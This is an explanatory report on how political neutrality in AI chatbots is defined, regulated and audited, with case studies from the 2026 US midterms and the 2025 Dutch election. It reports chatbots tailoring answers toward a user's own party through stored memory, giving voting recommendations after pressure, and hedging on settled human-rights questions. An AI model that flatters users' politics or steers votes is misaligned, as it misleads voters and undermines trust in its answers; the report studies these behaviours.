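Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that they saw nearly every model's answers this way on 18 of the 30 questions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) lists Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and respondents saw less slant.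 Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

This approach is appealing because the people who have to trust the answers also judge them. The Democrats' ratings are especially informative, since Democrats had no partisan reason to complain of a slant to the left.

A model could satisfy a definition of neutrality based on perceived slant by refusing to answer, because a refusal favors nobody. An accurate answer could also fail to meet the definition, because pointing out that one party's budget figures don't add up may look slanted to that party's voters. Westwood and colleagues doubt that unwelcome facts explain their results, because their questions mostly concerned values and members of both parties saw slant. They still advise against using perceived slant as the only criterion.

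Ratings from Democrats and Republicans also need to be reported separately. If every Democrat thought an answer leaned right and every Republican thought it leaned equally far left, the average would be zero even though nobody considered the answer neutral.

### Balanced approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, set a more demanding standard, which is that people on both sides of an issue should approve of the answer. Their definition, maximum equal approval, works as follows:

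1. Measure how much each side approves of each possible answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Discard an answer if another one has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier.
3. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

Suppose a model could give three answers to the question about nurses.

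| Answer | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | On the frontier, but with a large gap |
| B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | Maximum equal approval |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Discarded, because both sides prefer B |

Without the second step, C would win because it has no gap, even though everyone prefers B. The result also depends on which answers the researchers test. If nobody had written B, C would be on the frontier and would win.

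Choosing the answer with the smallest gap in approval can give odd results when there are few answers to choose from. If one answer has approval of 0.90 from one side and 0.60 from the other, and a second has 0.55 and 0.62, both are on the frontier and the second has the smaller gap. But choosing the second over the first raises one side's approval by 0.02 and lowers the other's by 0.35. A rule that maximizes the approval of the less satisfied side would choose the first. Stray and colleagues show that these rules agree if the frontier is continuous, and found that the choice of rule made little difference in their data.

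The test of the definition covered 20 divisive US issues with 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each question received eight answers: a default answer from each of five models, plus a conservative, a liberal and a balanced answer from GPT 5.4. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing where the answers came from. The table shows average approval.

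| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers of four of the five models appealed more to liberals. Grok's appealed to both sides about equally but resembled answer C, since they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side's approval of it was only 0.06 lower than for an answer that took that side, which suggests that a balanced model would not lose many users.

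These averages hide some large differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Most of the models' default answers leaned conservative on school vouchers and on protecting hate speech under the First Amendment. "Sides" here means positions on one issue, which often cut across party lines. For example, participants' views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to how liberal or conservative they were overall.

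A definition of neutrality based on approval from both sides fails when both sides share a mistake. If supporters and opponents of foreign aid all believe that it takes up a fifth of the budget, an answer that repeats the error may win more approval than one that gives the true figure.

### Editorial rules for each type of question

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets different rules for AI answers depending on the type of request, much as newspaper editors do for news reports and opinion columns. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues interviewed experts in journalism, law, foreign policy and other fields, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart that first classifies the user's request and then applies the rules for that type. The table gives four of the types, with invented examples.

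| Request | Example | What neutrality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for one side | "Write a speech against recruiting foreign nurses." | Write it well. Refusing is a failure of neutrality. |
| Contains a false or insulting premise | "Why are foreign nurses all unqualified?" | Correct the premise without overcorrecting. |
| Asks what should happen | "Should we recruit more of them?" | Present the positions without steering the user. |
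| Open-ended | "What has recruitment done to hospitals?" | Call the matter "nuanced" only if it really is. |

The rules also prohibit treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Two experts applied the rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on whether each answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way the answers leaned. An AI judge developed with other expert-labeled answers reached an F1 of 0.86 on neutrality.

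The main advantage of such rules is that they do not penalize a one-sided speech that a user requested. Their main weakness is that requests can be hard to classify. "Why does the government let foreign nurses take local jobs?" contains a premise that some economists would call false and others would call true in certain regions, and the model must settle that dispute before it can choose a rule. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have reached different verdicts.

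### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia's editors have worked under a neutrality policy for more than two decades. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* condenses this policy into eight criteria for AI judges. An article should present the significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, take no side, separate facts from opinions, and avoid exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as facts. Its language should be factual, even in tone, and free of judgment.

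Four AI judges used these criteria to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. They found bias in 39 percent of the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the model Grok, and in 30 percent of Wikipedia's. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased. But they disagreed about how many articles were neutral. DeepSeek rated 87 percent of them neutral, and Claude only 25 percent.

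The written criteria may have had little influence. When the researchers removed them from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. The judges may have been applying their own idea of neutrality, much as smaller models relied on label names instead of the codebook's definitions.

The strength of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy is that it gives each viewpoint space according to its prominence in reliable published sources, not the number of people who hold it, so a popular conspiracy theory does not get half an article. The policy works less well for new candidates or controversies that reliable sources have barely covered. It also depends on agreement about which sources are reliable, and critics who accuse Wikipedia of left-wing bias reject its choice of sources. Because the policy was written for an encyclopedia, it gives no guidance on how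 to respond to a user who wants a persuasive speech.

### One false claim, five verdicts

Suppose a voter asks a language model to summarize two candidates' speeches about hospitals. The first candidate wants to recruit nurses abroad. The second wants to train local nurses and says half of all nurses are already foreign, but the official figure is 15 percent. The model could repeat the second candidate's figure without comment, repeat it and add the official one, or leave it out. None of the studies tested this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

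| Definition | Version it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Any of the three | The model only has to do the same when the first candidate makes the false claim. |
| No perceived slant | Probably no comment or omission | The second candidate's supporters may see a correction as an attack. |
| Balanced approval | Depends on the readers | A correction wins only if enough of the second candidate's supporters accept it. |
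| Editorial rules | Correction | A false figure should not appear equal to an accurate one. |
| Wikipedia's policy | Correction, if reliable sources supply one | The summary should separate facts from contested claims. |

A judge who looks for symmetry between the two candidates within one summary could penalize the correction, because only one of them received a caveat. A fair test would compare this summary with one in which the other candidate makes an equally false claim.

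Suppose the first candidate's supporters rate the corrected version 0.75 and the second candidate's supporters rate it 0.45, while the two groups rate the version without comment 0.60 and 0.65, respectively. Balanced approval then selects the version without comment, which leaves voters misinformed. If the second candidate's supporters valued accuracy and rated the corrected version 0.70, balanced approval would select that version.

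The editorial rules and Wikipedia's policy handle the case best, though neither fits it perfectly. The rules about false premises apply to what the user says, not to what a politician says in a speech the user wants summarized. Wikipedia's criteria, read leniently, accept "she said that half of all nurses are foreign" without a correction, because she did say it. Any correction also has to be kept separate from the candidate's words, or the summary will attribute to her a figure she never gave.

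### False balance

A general objection to balanced answers is that presenting two claims as equals misleads people when the evidence favors one of them. Balance can also weaken answers to questions on which there is broad moral agreement. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, offered a range of viewpoints 69 percent of the time.

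Tests of bias can also reward models for arguing both sides of fringe proposals. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reruns a Washington Post test that counted an answer as balanced if it gave arguments from both sides. A model could therefore look biased for giving only one side on a fringe proposal, such as military conquest. To avoid this, the rerun kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent when the rerun removed the test's 30-word limit, and to 34 percent when it removed all of the test's special instructions.

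One reply is that models should be neutral about values and accurate about facts. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions like "Do you favor carbon taxes?" over questions like "Is climate change occurring?" But they concede that values and facts are hard to separate, since people's values affect which sources they trust, and facts about a policy's consequences can change what people want.

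They also expect that seeking approval will make answers more truthful, because readers will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They have not tested this, and it seems least likely to work for falsehoods that one side firmly believes and the other knows little about.

Stray and colleagues suggest deciding which views to include by how many people hold them, using the same kind of proportional rule that can protect like-minded groups in a debate summary. This excludes fringe views but includes popular views that are mistaken. They accept including those views, except in cases such as incitement to violence, because they believe that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy.

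The objection is much weaker when a model treats reporting a view as separate from endorsing it. An answer can report that many voters believe half of all nurses are foreign, explain what worries them, and still state that the actual figure is 15 percent. The objection remains serious for definitions that measure only whether an answer treats both sides equally or pleases them equally.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

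Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Every answer on a political topic takes some position. Even a commitment to neutrality favors values such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral midpoint, because moderate views are political views too.
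3. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can verify neutrality. The consequences of an answer are uncertain, and the intentions behind it are hidden.
5. Models learn from biased data and biased human raters, and their output is partly random. A model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer.

They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees.

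The point about tolerance rules out neutrality toward every possible value, including intolerance, but few users need that. A voter comparing two candidates who both accept elections needs a summary that is neutral between them, and the values the candidates share do not favor either one. Fisher and colleagues allow that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

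The lack of a neutral midpoint is a good reason not to define neutrality as centrism. It is also a problem for Phan and colleagues' training method, which rewards answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. Symmetry and balanced approval don't need a midpoint, because symmetry compares how a model treats each side and balanced approval compares how each side responds to the model.

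Refusing to answer sometimes helps the stronger side. For example, a model that refuses to discuss any candidate probably helps the one voters already know. This is a reason for models not to refuse, but it doesn't show that a fair answer is impossible.

The claim about verification is weaker, because an answer could be neutral even if nobody could prove it, and researchers can compare answers to mirrored requests without knowing anyone's intentions. Bias in the training data and randomness in the output make neutrality difficult, and a single answer may fall short, but they don't make neutrality impossible in principle. The argument therefore rules out absolute neutrality, but not neutrality between named parties in a specified respect.

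Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality, each with a drawback. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's politics, or disclose its general leanings. The eighth is a market in which many systems with different biases compete. Some of these conflict, since a system cannot both treat all users alike and adapt to each user's politics.

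### What the US government requires

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and nonpartisan, and to acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

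The order does not define neutrality precisely enough to test. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the perceived-slant study, said in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The ban on *intentional* bias also depends on developers' motives, which buyers cannot observe. The order's only example of an "ideological dogma" is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause associated with the left, so the rule itself would do poorly on a test of symmetry.

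In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires new contracts to include terms on both principles, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documentation about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may request the results of bias tests, such as a test with pairs of political prompts, which measures symmetry. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

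The rules were in force in late 2026, but agencies worded them differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on October 19. The clause omits an earlier draft's ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time.

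The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory in an October 20 memo and gave purchasing staff model contract language that they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it.

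## Tools that inform voters

The federal purchasing rules cover the models that agencies use, but not the chatbots that voters consult before filling in a ballot. To describe candidates' positions fairly, a chatbot first needs accurate information about who is on the ballot and what they have said.

### The tools and their users

General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on any subject, often after searching the web. Search engines show AI summaries above their links, so people read them without choosing to use AI. Voter guides list the races and candidates for a voter's address. Voting-advice applications ask voters for their opinions on a fixed list of statements and show which parties' positions are closest to theirs. Two established Dutch applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, do this without AI (Euronews, 2025). In a newer type, voters ask their own questions and a language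 model answers using only party programmes.

US voters have started to treat chatbots as nonpartisan researchers and an alternative to news coverage and voter guides, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026) cites two estimates of how many do so, 8 percent of US adults from the Pew Research Center and 40 percent from the National Conference on Citizenship, and attributes the difference to how the pollsters asked. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* and AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) report intended use.

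| Poll | Respondents | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Conference on Citizenship | Americans | Whether they had used AI to look up election information | 40% had |
| Caucus AI | US voters | Whether they would actively seek political information from chatbots | 21% of those under 35 and 8% of those over 65 would |
| AlgoSoc | More than 1,000 Dutch citizens | How likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% likely, 13% unsure, 77% unlikely |
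| Pew Research Center | Americans | How often they come across AI summaries in search results | 65% at least sometimes |

Someone who looked up a polling place could count as a user in the first poll, but looking up a polling place is much further from deciding how to vote than asking for advice on candidates. The last row matters because many people who would never ask a chatbot about politics still read AI summaries. In a poll by the newsletter Anchor Change and the Rainey Center, voters who had used, or might use, AI for political information most often wanted it to summarize news or political topics (44 percent) or to check claims (43 percent).

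### Five duties that can conflict

Suppose a voter asks which Senate candidate would recruit more foreign nurses. A good answer has to meet several demands, some of which conflict.

| Duty | What it requires | Where it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Report correctly what each candidate said | The answer is lopsided if only one candidate has talked about nurses |
| Equal coverage | Give the candidates similar attention | The tool may fill the quiet candidate's half with guesses |
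| Disclosure of sources | Show where each claim comes from | A link to a campaign site sends the voter to an advertisement |
| The same answer for every user | Ignore the user's own politics | The tool still needs the user's address to find the right race |
| No recommendation | Leave the choice to the voter | If only one candidate supports recruitment, an accurate answer is nearly a recommendation to a voter who wants more nurses |

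Most tests that journalists and researchers ran before the 2026 US midterms covered only one or two of these duties, so a chatbot could do well on one test and badly on another.

### Getting the ballot right

In October 2026 the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 of these guides. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48 percent of the guides, and they named the wrong district in 22 percent of the rest. About 41 percent of all the guides therefore gave the correct district.

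Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually gave no district. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude told a user in Wyoming that the Senate candidates were two people running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

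None of these errors obviously favors a party. But a chatbot that gets the district wrong can write a balanced comparison of two candidates the voter cannot vote for, and a test of slant would give it a perfect score. The Post's figures also don't describe the average voter, because choosing addresses in every county gives thinly populated counties the same weight as big cities. Cities are more often split among several districts, which makes the right one harder to find.

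Other tests produced very different error rates. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about registration, polling places, dates, mail voting, candidates and vote counting. Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported on that study, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes it. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* presents the company's own benchmark, in which experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics, the economy and other subjects.

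| Test | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, late 2025 | Factual error | Google AI 6.9%, ChatGPT 8.2% |
| States United Democracy Center, early 2026 | Factual error | 0% for both |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Wrong congressional district, where the guide named one | 22% |
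| Forum AI | Factual error, clear partisan lean or citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet, in answers about the midterms | 90% |

These results are compatible because the testers asked different things of different products. A chatbot can make no errors on common questions and still make many on questions that require matching an address to a district. An error rate also doesn't measure what an answer omits. The States United Democracy Center found that even in the improved answers, the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

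The 13.9 percent average depends on which chatbots the testers included. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors. Some errors were harmless, but those in 5.9 percent of all answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

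Forum AI's 90 percent figure is the hardest to use because it counts wrong dates, slanted answers and dubious links together. A reader cannot tell whether the answers were mostly false, slanted or badly sourced.

Companies often rely on warnings to make up for errors. Most of the Post's voter guides told users that the information could be wrong or sent them to an official lookup tool. But this advice often stood below hundreds of words of confident, partly incorrect text. ChatGPT and Claude also add a separate link to a trusted partner's website below many answers about elections. Amazon went further after the Post contacted it and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. (The Post has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.)

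### Sources that look independent

Some of the errors in the voter guides came from websites the chatbots consulted. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner told the Post he was surprised, since it was only a small test site, and he corrected the mistake. Another largely AI-generated site was among the sources the chatbots cited most.

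A source can also be accurate but one-sided. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, 19 answers, about half of the total, cited at least one article from a network of websites that look like local newspapers but promote Democratic candidates. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes one case, in which NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann.

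Ten such sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belonged to a group of 37 sites, most of which supported Democrats for federal, state or local office. NPR could not find out who ran them. The test is weak evidence about ChatGPT's answers in general, because it covered only about 40 answers and a citation does not show how much an article shaped the answer. It does show that an answer can favor a party even if the model itself has no political leaning.

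ChatGPT named its source, but that does little to protect voters, because anyone who followed the link would have found what looked like a local newspaper. The company that chooses which sites a chatbot may search can more easily notice the problem. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites.

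Chatbots seem better at rejecting outright falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back when NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested them on false stories spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search results did less well but still rejected the stories more often than not. This is probably because reliable sources usually contradict a false story. When there are 16 accurate articles about one candidate and none about the opponent, there is no false claim for other sources to contradict.

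Limiting a chatbot to reliable sites doesn't guarantee balance either. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which nearly 99 percent of the sources that chatbots cited had generally credible ratings from NewsGuard. The sources still leaned left overall, even when the researchers excluded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the most-cited source. The researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search systems or what is available online. A company that uses reliability ratings to choose sources also lets the ratings provider make part of the decision, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in companies using such ratings.

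### Answers that depend on the user

Most audits leave out what a chatbot has stored about the person asking. Researchers at Princeton University therefore tested ChatGPT through real users' accounts. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, the last days before the midterms, they recruited 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the researchers' questions through their account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

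The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory. To separate the effect of memory from random variation between runs, the researchers subtracted one difference from another:

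effect of memory = average difference in slant between answers with and without memory − average difference in slant between two answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone and suggest that the slant came from what the answers emphasized. They describe the results as preliminary.

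There are good reasons to consider a shift of 0.10 standard deviations unimportant. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of the answers a Democrat receives with memory would favor Democrats more than the average answer without memory does, compared with 50 percent if memory had no effect. No reader would notice that difference. The shift is also in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so most of it cancels out across the electorate. If 60 percent of users were Democrats and 40 percent Republicans, the net shift would be only 0.02 standard deviations toward the Democrats. And people who hear slightly more of what they already believe will seldom change their vote.

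But a small average shift can include a few large changes. The mean could be 0.08 points because every answer moves by 0.08, or because one answer in 36 moves by three points and the rest don't move. In the audit, for example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked for voting advice. One answer without memory was rated 0, while one with memory was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. If one answer in 36 changed that much, a million users asking one question each would receive about 28,000 such answers. Outright recommendations were far rarer than that in the audit, so most of the shift probably came from smaller changes.

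As with mislabeled statements, opposite slants may cancel out across the electorate, but each voter still gets a slanted answer. If memory gives each side a more flattering picture of its own candidate, the two sides will have less in common to argue about, even if the election result stays the same.

Giving every user the same answer can conflict with keeping answers balanced. ChatGPT's answer to an Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory moved the answer toward the user's party, which in this case made it more balanced. Switching memory off for political questions would have made ChatGPT more consistent across users but left this user with a more slanted answer.

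Switching memory off would not make the answers identical. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that a model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. ChatGPT also keeps and uses custom instructions, which may include the user's opinions, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) points out. A chatbot can also adapt to earlier remarks in the same conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) tests this in ChatGPT and Grok by having other language models play users with different political views. Answers can also differ between languages. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the research institute ISD, examines these differences along with accuracy and sourcing.

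Some of these differences are useful because they reflect where the user votes or what the user asked. A voter in Ohio should not get a list of Maine's candidates, and a voter who asks about prescription drugs should not have to read about tariffs. It is harder to defend an answer that changes because the chatbot has guessed the user's party from old conversations, since the user did not ask for this and may not know it happened.

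### Declining to recommend

In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. NPR obtained recommendations more easily. Four of the five chatbots it tested listed candidates to vote for, in some cases only after the reporter pushed. McQue (2026) warns in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that such advice could influence voters' decisions. The Princeton researchers sent standard questions and did not argue with the replies, so a chatbot that declines at first but gives in on the third request would look neutral in their audit but not in NPR's test.

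The Dutch data protection authority found a different problem before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Its *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, regardless of the user's question or instructions. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. If ten parties each matched an equal number of voters, any two of them would together come first only 20 percent of the time.

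A test for left-right slant might have found nothing wrong, because the chatbots favored one party on the left and one on the right, at the expense of all the others. They may have sorted voters into left and right and then named the most prominent party on each side, though the figures alone are not enough to confirm this. In a country with many parties, treating left and right equally is therefore much too weak a standard.

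The authority concluded that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, just as they refuse to help people build improvised weapons. It objected that nobody can check how a chatbot reaches its advice, and that the training data and web pages behind the advice may be wrong or out of date. Researchers told Euronews that chatbots giving such advice might count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

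The authority does not consider Kieskompas and StemWijzer to be giving voting advice, according to the Dutch publication Security Management. A voter who sees one party at the top of a list may still take that as advice. However, these tools differ from a chatbot because their statements and party positions are fixed and open to inspection, so a party that thinks it has been treated unfairly can point to the entry it disputes.

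A tool that uses a fixed list of statements can still favor a party, because somebody has to choose the statements. Suppose a voter agrees with party A on 80 percent of the statements about immigration and 40 percent of those about the economy, and with party B on 40 and 80 percent. If the tool shows the share of all statements on which the voter and each party agree, party A will score higher when the list has more statements about immigration than about the economy.

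| Statements in the tool | Match with party A | Match with party B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on immigration, 10 on the economy | 67% | 53% |
| 10 on immigration, 20 on the economy | 53% | 67% |

The voter's opinions and the parties' positions are the same in both rows, and every comparison is accurate. Only the mix of topics differs, and it determines which party comes first. Some tools let voters mark the topics they care about most, which gives them some control over the ranking.

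A chatbot that refuses to name a favorite can still influence voters indirectly, through which candidate it describes first, which issues it mentions and how much detail it gives. ChatGPT, for example, put McCann at the top of its list of candidates who cared about affordability without telling anybody to vote for him.

### Refusing when one candidate is better documented

A chatbot can refuse to recommend a candidate and still describe all of them. Refusing to describe them goes much further and probably helps the candidate voters already know. But describing them can help that candidate even more if information about the opponent is scarce.

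Suppose an incumbent and a challenger disagree on ten issues. Reliable sources show the incumbent's position on nine of them and the challenger's on three of those nine. A voter already knows both candidates' positions on two of those three issues, and only the incumbent's on four others. The table shows how many positions the voter knows after using the tool.

| What the tool does | Incumbent | Challenger | Gap |
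|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss the candidates | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Describes every position it can document | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Describes only issues on which it can document both | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Describes all ten after both candidates answer a questionnaire | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Refusing leaves the gap at four positions. Reporting everything the tool can support and nothing else, which is the best rule for accuracy, widens it to six. Covering only the shared issues keeps the gap at four and gives the voter a little more information than refusing, but it withholds two of the incumbent's positions that the voter did not know and that may matter for the decision. Being better known is not always an advantage, because a voter who learns three more of the incumbent's positions may dislike all three. In that case, refusing helps the incumbent by hiding them. Refusing affects the race either way, and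 the chatbot cannot predict which candidate will benefit.

The worst policy would be to refuse selectively, and a rule applied identically to every candidate can have that effect. A chatbot might, for example, say nothing about a candidate without two independent sources. If local news had covered the incumbent but barely mentioned the challenger, the voter would read a full profile of the incumbent and a sentence saying that little is known about the challenger. That would make the challenger seem to have few ideas. It would be fairer to tell the voter that local news had barely covered the challenger and to link to the challenger's own website.

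*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists also exploit subjects on which there is little online information, because a chatbot that finds few other sources may repeat theirs. Chatbots could have repeated the Kalamazoo Beacon's claims for the same reason in a House race with little local reporting. ChatGPT's claim that McCann had the most detailed published plan may have been true, but NPR had asked which candidates cared about affordability, and the level of detail in a candidate's published plan doesn't establish how much the candidate cares.

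Gehrke, in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, reports on audits by the campaign firm GPS Impact in New Jersey, Virginia and Tennessee. Campaigns appeared more often in AI answers if they used several platforms, such as a website, social media and video. Sometimes allowing AI systems to read their websites was enough to give them an advantage. GPS Impact advises campaigns, so it has reason to stress how much these steps help. If the firm is right, though, some of the imbalance in online material about candidates reflects the skill of their web staff, and a chatbot that gives each candidate space in proportion to what it finds online will pass that imbalance on to voters.

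### Party programmes or the open web

A tool that answers only from party programmes avoids many of these problems. It cannot cite a fake newspaper, each party decides what goes into its own programme, and voters can check the tool's answers against the programmes. The Stanford study found that carefully chosen evidence helps chatbots check facts, which gives this approach some support, although judging whether a claim is true is a different task from describing what a party wants.

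The Dutch comparison does not test this directly, because StemWijzer and Kieskompas differ from the chatbots in more than their sources. The two tools use fixed party positions and match voters to parties by a fixed calculation, while the chatbots had no fixed positions to work from and judged the match themselves. The chatbots might have favored the same two parties even if they had been given every programme. To find out, researchers would need to have one chatbot match the same voters twice, once with the programmes and once with web search, and compare both sets of answers with the positions the parties confirm.

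Programmes also leave out much of what voters want to know. Parties write them to win votes, so they tend to omit unpopular plans and broken promises. Programmes can also make parties look more alike than they are. Almost every manifesto that Benoit and colleagues studied favored decentralization, so a tool that used only those manifestos would show voters little difference between the parties on that issue. If a programme included a candidate's false claim that half of all nurses are foreign, such a tool would not correct it, because the official figure is in another document.

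| Voter's question | Answer from party programmes | Answer from the open web |
|---|---|---|
| What does the party promise on nurses? | Direct and easy to check | May mix the promise with commentary by opponents or supporters |
| Did it keep its last promise? | Usually missing, or told by the party itself | Available if journalists or officials recorded it |
| Is its figure for foreign nurses correct? | Cannot be checked | Can be checked, if the search finds a reliable source |
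| What has it said since the campaign began? | Out of date | Current, but harder to verify |

Many US candidates, especially in local races, have no party programme of their own, only campaign websites that vary in length. The closest substitute would be a questionnaire that asks every candidate the same questions. This works only if candidates reply, and a front-runner who is already well known has the least reason to.

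Some companies combine the two approaches by adding trusted data to web search. OpenAI and Anthropic partner with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, and Amazon said it designed Alexa to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia. All three companies' chatbots still made serious errors in the Post's test. A reliable source helps only if the chatbot uses it to answer the voter's question. To use one for a voter guide, the chatbot must first work out which district the voter lives in.

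## How to audit a model for partisan bias

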